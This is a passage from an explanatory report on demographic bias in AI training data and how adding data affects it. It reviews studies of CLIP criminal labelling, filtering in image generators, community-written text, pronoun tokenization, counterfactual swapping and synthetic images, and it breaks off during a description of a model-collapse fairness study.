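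Each model had to match every photograph to one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". OpenAI had used the last seven in its own test of CLIP, and the researchers added "human being". A standard formula turns CLIP's similarity scores into probabilities:

probability of label j = exp(100 × similarity to j) / sum of exp(100 × similarity) over all eight labels

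The factor of 100 makes the result very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If the similarity score for "criminal" is only 0.03 higher than for "human being", "criminal" receives about 20 times the probability.

Only three model designs were available in versions trained on each dataset. The two smaller designs, ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, each have about 150 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ViT-L-14 has about 428 million. The table gives the percentage of men whose photograph each model labelled "criminal", first for the version trained on LAION-400M and then for the one trained on LAION-2B-en.

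| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

In the large model, the figure rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In ViT-B-32, it fell by 20 and 47 points, respectively. People usually quote these numbers from the study, often as if they were relative changes.

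Labelling fewer people as criminals didn't always narrow the gap between groups. With the larger dataset, ViT-B-32 labelled fewer men in every group as criminals, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 points to 46. The model became worse by a measure of association bias.

For Black men, the large model mostly replaced one accusation with another. "Suspicious person" lost about as many points as "criminal" gained, and "human being" hardly changed. The switch went the other way for Black women in ViT-B-32, where "criminal" fell by about 70 points and "suspicious person" rose by 62. But accusations did increase overall for some groups in the large model, where "human being" fell by 56 points for white women and by 41 for Latina women.

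The rates of animal labels were close to zero with either dataset and fell by a percentage point or two for a few groups in ViT-B-32. They were too low to begin with for the study to provide much evidence on whether more data reliably fixes this kind of recognition error while leaving criminal stereotypes in place, which would fit the history of the gorilla label.

An earlier version of the research shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested one large design and reported that the larger dataset doubled the "criminal" rate for Black women and quintupled it for Black men. Adding smaller models the following year produced results in the opposite direction. The 14 models are versions of five designs, some saved at neighbouring points in the same training run, so there are only three comparisons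 between the datasets.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily reverse the results by choosing different labels, a different sentence around the labels or a different model. The model also had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option such as "man in a grey T-shirt", and a neutral face against a plain background looks rather like a police photograph. This may have raised the "criminal" rate for everyone, but it would not explain why the rate was highest for Black men in almost every case.

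The main limitation for the question of representation is that the researchers compared datasets of different total size, not datasets with different shares of Black or Latino people. Nobody had balanced either dataset. The study is good evidence that collecting several times more data doesn't reliably remove a criminal stereotype, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer added a million well-chosen pictures of Black men.

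### Newer evidence on size

Both LAION studies concern datasets and models from the early 2020s, and many developers have since moved to more carefully filtered collections, but some later studies have similar findings. Girrbach and colleagues cite an audit by Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) that found stronger gender and racial skew in CLIP models trained on the larger LAION dataset. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares CLIP models that differ in design, size, dataset and dataset size. According to its title, the training data predicts bias.

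The best evidence in favour of more data comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which measured the accuracy of 194 models, each on the group it handled worst. In one test, models judged whether a celebrity had blond hair. Blond men are rare in the test collection, and a model that associates blond hair with women does badly on them. In another test, models classified cars as city or country types, using artificial pictures that could show a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light.

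Models trained on more data tended to do better on their worst group. The rank correlation between the amount of data and worst-group performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. The correlation with the number of parameters was 0.48 for hair but 0.05 for cars. When the researchers compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did about 4 points worse on cars on average, although the results varied widely.

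How developers selected the data also seemed to matter. Among datasets of roughly two billion pairs, models trained on a filtered dataset averaged 78.7 percent on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered one. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to selection alone, which is probably too strong, since those averages cover different models. But models trained on carefully selected datasets also tended to do better in comparisons that held the model design fixed.

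These results contradict the LAION studies less than they seem to. Like *Gender Shades*, the blond hair and pickup truck tests have correct answers, and a larger dataset contains more of the unusual combinations a model needs in training, such as men with blond hair. Neither test measures whether a model portrays a group in a demeaning way.

### Filters decide who remains

Developers filter web data before training on it, removing pornography, violence, hate and captions that don't match their images. Each filter also changes who is in the dataset, though few people will notice this in a large collection.

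Some text filters use a blocklist, which discards any page that contains a forbidden word, regardless of how the page uses it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text, and found that its blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Sexual terms appear in pornography, but also in gay people's writing about their health or relationships. A filter meant to protect a group from abuse can also remove what its members write about themselves.

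Image filters have a similar problem, which OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* documents. Before releasing DALL·E 2, an image generator, in 2022, OpenAI trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set them to catch nearly everything, accepting many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

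To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first generated more men than women, while the second generated almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14 percent, but of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suggested that this happened because the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

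Those percentages imply a small change in the overall balance. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to about 48 percent of the total. The change for chief executives was much more visible, so counts across a whole dataset may not reveal larger effects on particular subjects.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats but three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, the company trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the guess to calculate a weight:

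weight = P(unfiltered, given the picture) / P(filtered, given the picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had thinned out, such as pictures of women. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

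OpenAI aimed only to undo the filter's effect, so the generator went back to drawing more male than female executives. But the method may also have made the average portrayal of women less sexualised than in the original data, because it restored women's share by giving more weight to pictures that had passed a filter for sexual content. OpenAI did not report testing this.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, though the document gives no figures for the change.

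Women were no longer scarce in DALL·E 3's images, which by default tended to show people who looked white, female and young. Yet early versions occasionally produced suggestive pictures, particularly of women, from innocent prompts, such as one describing a woman named Sarah with her mouth open in shock. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the looser filters, and it added other safeguards before release. The early versions nevertheless show that a generator can draw plenty of women and still sexualise them.

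Filtering out unsafe pictures can leave harmful captions in the dataset. LAION supplied an image-based score that developers could use to remove unsafe material. Birhane and colleagues found likely hateful captions on 0.24 percent of the pictures that passed the recommended threshold, compared with about 6 percent of those that failed. Some harmless pictures had captions about sexual violence against women. The researchers recommend checking both text and images, and letting developers set the threshold for each use, since a generator for children's books needs a stricter one than a generator for stock photographs.

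### Whether generators exaggerate their data

If generators add a skew of their own, better data can fix only part of the problem. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar tested this on Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. For each occupation they calculated:

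amplification = | G − 50 | − | T − 50 |

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures but 10 percent in the generated ones, the generated percentage is 40 points from an even split and the training percentage is 25 points from it, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

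This first comparison gave the 12.57 points mentioned earlier. But the prompts didn't state a person's gender, while almost 60 percent of the training captions did, and people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics but 30 percent of the male ones.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men. At those rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't mention gender. Women are 20 percent of all the mechanics but only about 10 percent of those whose captions just say "mechanic". If a generator given the prompt "mechanic" exactly reproduces the proportions in that second group, about 10 percent of the mechanics it draws will be women. It will seem to have halved women's share, even though it matches the pictures captioned with that word alone.

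The researchers made captions and prompts more alike in several ways, and measured amplification again:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
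| The same, using only captions that don't state gender | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the result look slightly better than it is, because many of those captions specified a gender, which the generator drew 98 percent of the time. The last row is a fairer test, and it shows that about a sixth of the original amplification remains. Some of the remainder may come from CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published.

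The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on the share of women pictured. Women made up 9.4 percent of the pictures for "a portrait photo of an attorney" but 65.1 percent for "a photo of an attorney at work". A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could conclude that the generator either nearly excludes female lawyers or favours them.

A claim that a generator exaggerates imbalances in its training data is weak unless researchers have matched the captions to the prompts and tried several wordings. Friedrich and colleagues (2023) reported amplification in Stable Diffusion, but they selected training pictures by their similarity to the prompt, not by the words in their captions. The results from matched captions apply to two early versions of Stable Diffusion and to gender in English captions, and newer generators could behave differently.

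Matching prompts to the training captions changes the explanation for the skew, but real users who type short prompts such as "a mechanic" still get mostly men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. If a developer adds thousands of pictures captioned "female mechanic", the generator may become better at drawing female mechanics on request but still draw men when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Captioning the same pictures "mechanic" would be more likely to change the default.

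## Adding examples made or chosen by the group itself

Collecting more web data adds more of what people already write about a group, much of it by outsiders. Developers can instead add text and pictures that members of the group have made or chosen. The case for adding data is strongest here, because these additions can change how the group is portrayed as well as the number of examples.

### Text by a group and text about it

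Suppose 1,000 web pages mention blind people, and blind people wrote 200 of them. A stereotype of helplessness appears in 10 percent of the pages by blind writers and 50 percent of the rest, or 42 percent overall. If a developer adds 1,000 more pages by blind writers, the overall rate falls to 26 percent.

The added pages have to mention blindness, though. A model can't connect a blind cook's recipe blog to the word "blind" if the blog never mentions that the cook is blind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that this is a general problem with web text. Pages rarely state who wrote them, and when a page names a group, the writer is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member. A model therefore learns what follows "a blind person" largely from sighted writers.

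To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered questions about their own identity, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four language models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as someone with each identity, and used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations.

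For the question about life in America, each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each of six measures on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

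The highest count, 23 of 24, was for white people, who are well represented on the web. The researchers suggest that white people seldom mention their own race, so the phrase "white person" comes mostly from others. If that's right, outsiders can determine how a group is portrayed even when the group writes a large part of the training data.

A further test supports this explanation. Names often accompany text as bylines, so the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers mostly moved closer to those of Black participants but did not fully match them. Using names had a smaller effect for white identities.

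The models' answers were also less varied than people's on almost every measure. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns, while one non-binary participant explained that they use both "he" and "they". Adding text written by group members may not fix this, because a model that favours the most likely answer could lose the variety in their accounts as easily as it does with outsiders' accounts.

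### News about LGBTQ+ people and tweets by them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson make no claim about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities. The closest test is *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which compares news about LGBTQ+ people with tweets it describes as the community's own.

They first asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. From the answers they drew 182 statements and combined them with names, pronouns and nine identities to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For a model that predicts text from left to right, each sentence gets the score

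score = sum of log P(word, given the words before it), over the words both sentences share

The sum leaves out the identity term, so the comparison isn't directly affected by "heterosexual" being a rarer word than "gay". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the sentence about LGBTQ+ people higher, and 50 is neutral. Twenty models averaged 66.5, and all were above 50.

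The researchers then fine-tuned 16 of the models (trained them a little further), one copy of each on 118,894 American news articles and another on 4.3 million tweets. Both collections held about 4.1 million sentences, so the amount of text can't explain a difference in results. A year earlier, in *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), the team had predicted that text by queer people would work better than news about them.

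| | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models below 50 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Tweets lowered the score more than news did in 14 of the 16 models. Their average of 49.5 is close to the neutral score of 50 only because it combines models that stayed above 50 with others that fell well below it, such as GPT-2 XL, which dropped from 66.2 to 36.7. Measured by distance from 50, tweets did only slightly better than news, and either kind of text produced most of the improvement. Felkner and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what a score below 50 means. Such a score indicates that a model attaches the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people, which is less harmful for some stereotypes than for others.

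Fine-tuning also worked best on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general and much less well on those about smaller groups, such as non-binary and asexual people. Felkner and colleagues think that labelling the training text by identity and balancing it could help.

It is unclear whether authorship explains the difference between tweets and news. The researchers found the tweets by searching for the bill numbers of anti-transgender legislation and for hashtags such as #KillTheBill, and they do not report checking who wrote them. Allies or journalists presumably wrote some of them. The tweets also differ from the articles in tone and purpose, since many were written to oppose the prejudices in the test. A fairer comparison would use posts by group members and by sympathetic outsiders, from the same site and on the same subjects.

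### Repeating the test on larger models

The largest model that Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned had 1.5 billion parameters. Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, repeated part of the experiment on three models with 7 or 8 billion. They used only the news articles, of which they recovered 91,805, because Twitter had closed the service that researchers used to retrieve tweets. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces computation by freezing the original model and training a small set of added numbers, here about 0.04 percent of the model's size.

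On pairs about gender identity, the score fell from 74.8 to 58.8 for Llama 3, from 86.8 to 44.1 for Mistral and from 74.9 to 21.1 for Gemma. Gemma ended further from neutral than it began, but on the opposite side. Scores for individual terms changed erratically. In Llama 3 the score for "transgender" rose from 80.5 to 84.7, and in Mistral the score for "gay" fell from 96.9 to 16.6.

The replication confirms that text about a group can shift a model's associations, sometimes too far, even when outsiders wrote it. It doesn't show whether text by the group's own members does better in larger models, which is the more interesting claim. Menke and Hagendorff describe their articles as the work of outsiders and call for larger collections by queer authors.

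Both studies leave three other questions open. The first is whether the results apply to today's leading models, which are far larger. Menke and Hagendorff warn that their findings may not hold above 10 billion parameters. The second is whether the change lasts. Neither team trained its models further to check, and in the CLIP experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, a final stretch of training on the original data could undo earlier balancing. The third is whether the change carries over to new prompts. Both teams scored sentences built from fixed templates, and those scores are little evidence of how a model would portray a lesbian character in a story.

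Newer versions of the test cover other languages. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) describes a Dutch version based on a survey of 43 queer people. The average score across models was close to neutral, but some models scored as high as 97 for transgender and non-binary identities, which suggests caution about averages. Stereotypes may differ between countries, so *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supplements a German translation with sentences based on the experiences of queer people in Germany.

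### Pictures chosen by residents

Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, tried a similar approach with pictures. For each country, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, covering nine subjects, such as food, clothing and architecture, in both traditional and modern forms. The resulting dataset, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), has 134 to 189 pictures for each of the five countries in the experiment: China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria.

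The contributors used their own photographs or links they found through Google. Many of the pictures may therefore come from the web, as LAION's did, and the main difference is that residents selected and described them.

A generator trained on so few pictures tends to memorise them. The researchers wanted Stable Diffusion to learn what, say, a Nigerian street looks like without copying the 13 city pictures from Nigeria. Their method, Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning (SCoFT), adds three things to ordinary training with LoRA:

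- A memorisation penalty. A captioning program writes a plainer description of each picture, and the generator pays a penalty if it responds very differently to the resident's caption and the plain one. This makes it harder for a detailed caption to call up one particular training picture.
- A perceptual comparison. At intervals the generator produces a complete picture, and a second network compares its high-level features with those of the resident's picture. Small differences in colour therefore count for less than differences in objects and buildings.
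- A contrast with the old model. The original Stable Diffusion draws its own version of the same scene, with the same layout, and the researchers use the result as an example of what to avoid.

The contrast uses this penalty:

penalty = max(d(new, resident's) − λ × d(new, original's) + m, 0)

Here d is the perceptual distance between two pictures, λ sets how much weight the original model's picture gets, and m is a margin. With λ at 1, the penalty is zero once the new picture is closer to the resident's picture than to the original model's by at least m. The resident's picture and the original model's have matching layouts, so they differ mostly in how they portray the culture. For instance, Stable Diffusion often drew traditional buildings as run-down, so training pushes the generator away from drawing them that way.

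Fifty-one people, each with at least five years' experience of one of the countries, ranked four pictures for each prompt from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Version | Rank for least stereotypical | Rank for least offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Residents' pictures with the memorisation penalty | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| With the perceptual comparison added | 2.34 | 2.30 |
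| With the contrast added | 1.91 | 1.78 |

This is better evidence about portrayal than a bias score, because people who knew the country judged complete pictures. Participants found the first fine-tuned version less offensive than the original 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The later versions used the same residents' pictures and improved on it further, which suggests that the training method mattered as much as the data.

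The rankings show only which picture was better, so even the top-ranked picture may have been stereotyped. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a version on pictures that outsiders had selected with equal care, so we don't know how much the residents in particular contributed. A handful of contributors will also have blind spots about a country as large as India, and the researchers acknowledge that the dataset needs more checking.

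The method was designed for prompts that name a country. It improves the picture of "a family in Nigeria", but it isn't meant to make Nigerian families appear more often when the prompt just says "a family". Liu and colleagues show promising examples for some general prompts and for subjects outside their nine categories, such as bedrooms, but they didn't have people rate those separately.

### Pronouns that arrive in pieces

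Sometimes a group's own words are so rare that a model handles them badly before it has learned anything about the group. For example, some non-binary people use pronouns such as "xe", "xem" and "xir". In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem with these words to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Many language models use byte-pair encoding, in which the tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until its vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words such as "her" end up whole, but rare ones stay in pieces, so "xem" becomes "x" and "em", and "xir" becomes "x" and "ir". Those pieces also occur in many unrelated words, which makes it harder for the model to learn that together they form a pronoun.

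The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models, by giving each model a sentence stating a person's pronouns and having it choose the pronoun missing from the next sentence. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was right 96.8 percent of the time for "he" and 0.7 percent for "xe". They then fine-tuned it on 462,345 Wikipedia biographies after replacing between 10 and 50 percent of the pronouns with forms of "xe". Some versions kept the ordinary tokenizer, while others had a single token for each form of "xe".

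| Share of pronouns replaced | Ordinary tokens | Whole-word tokens | Whole-word tokens, training only the token representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37.8% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 26.8% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 26.7% | 58.4% |

With ordinary tokens, five times as many examples of "xe" brought no improvement. Whole-word tokens more than doubled accuracy at the lowest share of examples. The best results came from freezing most of the model and training only the numbers for each token, so that the model could apply the grammar it had already learned from "he" and "she" to the new words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still preferred ungrammatical phrases such as "the xe" in 89.5 percent of cases, compared with 27.0 percent with whole-word tokens.

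But in the version that reached 58.4 percent, accuracy fell from 96.8 to 77.5 percent on "he" and from 71.6 to 58.2 percent on "she". Ovalle and colleagues consider some loss of accuracy acceptable when the fix helps the worst-served group.

People who use "xe" did not write these biographies, so the experiment did not measure the value of their own writing. It did show a problem that their writing would also face. Developers normally fix the tokenizer before the main training run, and the tokenizer then breaks community writing added later into fragments. The largest model in the study, with 1.4 billion parameters, followed the same pattern, but much larger models may learn to process the fragments well.

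### Consent and control

Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that a group benefits from being in the data. She argues that when companies answer criticism by promising more inclusive data, they admit that the old system did harm but take for granted that a better version should exist. This leaves out the option of not collecting the data or not building the system. The companies also gain good publicity, more detailed data and an argument against regulation.

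Her examples show that including people in data can harm them. Low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make face recognition data more diverse. Records that identify a group can also help someone target it, as when American officials used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Crooks and Currie (2021) add in *Numbers will not save us* that data work can fall to the communities already suffering the harm.

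The objection is strongest for surveillance, because people may be safer if a face recognition system can't identify them. But a generative model will portray a group whether or not its members contribute data, and if they don't, the portrayal will be based only on outsiders' descriptions. Hoffmann could reply that she objects to exactly this pressure on a group to hand over its material or accept a worse portrayal.

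Consent is a weak point even in the careful projects. The 295 people in the WinoQueer survey agreed to take part, but the team collected the tweets through Twitter's research service, under the site's terms, and removed personal details. Ziems and colleagues note that people whose online text is used to train language models often don't know it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they added their residents' pictures to a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on images used without consent. They also warn that someone could easily reverse their method to produce the most offensive pictures possible.

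Community-governed data projects are a partial answer. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings from speakers of the Māori language to build speech recognition tools, and it licenses the data on terms meant to keep the benefits with Māori. This lets a community decide what its data is for and gives it the power to refuse, which Hoffmann finds missing. However, speech recognition tools do not portray people, so the project is evidence about control but not about stereotypes. Such a licence also depends on the community still holding the data. Developers can copy members' posts from a public web archive without asking, and removing the posts' influence from a trained model is difficult.

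## Adding machine-made examples

Text and pictures by members of under-represented groups are scarce, and collecting them properly takes time and consent. Software can make any number of examples of any group. The simplest programs copy an existing text and change only the group it mentions, while generative models can write or draw new examples.

### Swapping the group in a copied sentence

Counterfactual augmentation starts with a list of word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". A program finds each sentence in the training text that contains any of these words and adds a copy with each listed word swapped for its partner. For example, it copies "The engineer said she had checked her figures" as "The engineer said he had checked his figures". The developer then trains the model on both the original text and the copies. In the combined text, "engineer" appears equally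 often with "she" and with "he", so a model that matches the frequencies in its data should be equally likely to use either word with "engineer".

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists swapping as a primary way to add data about under-represented groups. Swapping gendered words also changes how the groups are portrayed. In the hypothetical collection, 60 percent of the 200 biographies of women and 20 percent of the 800 biographies of men contain caring words. Adding a swapped copy of each biography gives 1,000 for each gender. The women's set then contains 120 caring originals and 160 caring copies of men's biographies, or 28 percent, and the men's set has the same rate. Representation bias and association bias both fall to zero, and nobody has to label the caring words. The swap also evens out every other ungendered word, including possible proxies.

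Some developers train only on the swapped copies, to offset what a model has already learned from the originals. In the example, the copies would give women the men's 20 percent and men the women's 60 percent, so too much of this training could reverse the stereotype.

An early success came in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", a biased program tends to link "she" to the nurse whatever the context. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues reduced this bias in 2018 by swapping gendered words in the training data.

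Parihar and colleagues tested the method again by further training five small language models on swapped news commentary. They scored the models on StereoSet, a test with several possible completions for each sentence. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks the stereotypical completion above one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is neutral. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one. The table gives the results for GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words.

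| Training | GPT-2 stereotype score | GPT-2 language score | BERT stereotype score | BERT language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.17 | 77.46 | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| Swapped sentences | 57.34 | 69.61 | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| Swapped sentences, rewritten with more context | 56.13 | 75.25 | 57.75 | 78.67 |

Plain swapping moved GPT-2 almost halfway to neutral but hardly changed BERT, and it made both models noticeably worse at language. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to the swapped sentences being too simple and too unlike ordinary text. They had a larger model, Llama 3, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the 30 percent whose meaning was most uncertain to the smaller model. This restored most of the lost language ability. However, the added context comes from another language model, and a filter for confusing sentences won't remove a stereotype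 that is clearly written.

Results on larger models are less consistent. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with one similar to swapping, in which models are trained on sentences that contradict stereotypes. This training moved the gender score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 60.3 to 40.1 on CrowS-Pairs, another test with a neutral score of 50. The model ended about as far from neutral as it began, but on the opposite side, which suggests that the training went too far. On StereoSet, its gender score fell only from 75.3 to 69.1, which suggests that the training barely worked.

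### What swapping cannot supply

Some swaps produce nonsense, such as "He gave birth to twins". The right swap can also depend on context. "Her" becomes "his" in "her figures" but "him" in "I phoned her", and a program that swaps "Black" and "white" has to leave "Black Friday" alone. In languages such as Spanish, nouns and adjectives also change with gender, so a simple word list is not enough.

Many groups have no obvious counterpart to swap in. Writers rarely specify that a woman can hear, so a program that replaces "hearing" with "deaf" has few sentences to change. A sentence about a Korean family could become one about any of dozens of ethnic groups. Parihar and colleagues worked mainly with swaps between men and women, and they say later work should cover non-binary people.

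Swapping can also erase real differences. "Women in Switzerland gained the national vote in 1971" becomes false if the program changes "women" to "men". And a copy contains no more information about a group than the original. If a developer adds a thousand stories about deaf children by changing one word in stories about hearing children, the new stories will contain nothing about sign language.

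One response is to decide case by case whether a person's group should change the answer. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the two prompts should get the same answer, should get different answers, or could reasonably get either. A man and a woman who ask for help with a cover letter should probably get the same answer, but they may need different answers to a question about cancer screening.

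The team, mostly at Meta, used the pairs that call for equal answers in reinforcement learning instead of adding them to the training text. Ordinary reinforcement learning had widened the differences between groups, partly because the program that scored the answers gave identical text a higher score when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. The most successful of the four remedies they tried swapped the gender or race in each answer, scored it alongside answers written for the other group under the same prompt, and penalised any difference in the average scores. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. A developer who evens out the training text may therefore see some of the bias return in post-training.

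### Pictures made to order

Changing a person's apparent ethnicity in a photograph means redrawing the person, so word swaps don't work on photographs. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) at the AI video company Runway generated new pictures instead. They filled in a template with combinations of age, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing, location and type of shot, using 57 ethnicities and 170 professions. A language model expanded these into fuller descriptions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) produced about 89,000 pictures from them.

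They then fine-tuned SDXL itself and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pictures. They trained one version of each model with captions that stated ethnicity and gender, and another with captions that left them out. To test the results, they generated ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender. They then used an image-recognition model to sort the people in the pictures by perceived gender and skin tone.

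| Generator | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned, captions state the group | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned, captions omit the group | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned, captions state the group | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned, captions omit the group | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |

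The older generator changed a great deal, and the newer one much less. In the older generator, the number of women per man rose from 0.45 to 0.89, and the number of dark-skinned people per light-skinned person rose from 0.22 to 0.55. These are the paper's headline gains of 97.7 percent for gender and 150 percent for skin tone. The skin-tone figures are rough, because the recognition model agreed with human labels of skin tone on only 63.4 percent of a sample, compared with 99.9 percent for gender.

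The share of each skin tone in the generated pictures also followed the mix in the training pictures. After training on 11,900 pictures of only dark-skinned people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated dark-skinned people 81 percent of the time. After training on 35,600 pictures split equally among light, medium and dark skin tones, it generated 39 percent light, 26 percent medium and 34 percent dark. A developer who knows the target share can therefore get fairly close to it by adjusting the training mix, at least with this model.

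None of these figures measures portrayal. Esposito and colleagues asked people to compare pictures for realism and face quality, but not for stereotypes, and they left sexualised portrayals of women to future work. Nobody knows whether the added pictures of women engineers show them doing engineering. The template offered only two kinds of clothing, "work clothes" and "ethnic clothes", and the second leaves the generator to determine what, say, a Kenyan accountant wears. The researchers chose who would appear, but SDXL produced the poses and expressions, and both fine-tuned generators were trained on those too.

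### A model trained on its own biographies

Generated examples become riskier when a model's output trains its successor, because errors can build up. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with every profession equally common. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle for five rounds.

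The model generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography and wrote the rest, which was a little over half of the text on average. In few-shot generation, it received three human-written biographies from one profession and wrote a new one.

The main measure of bias comes from a recognition task. The model reads a human-written biography that it hasn't trained on and chooses between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, the researchers compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies:

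gender gap = √( average over professions of (accuracy on men − accuracy on women)² )

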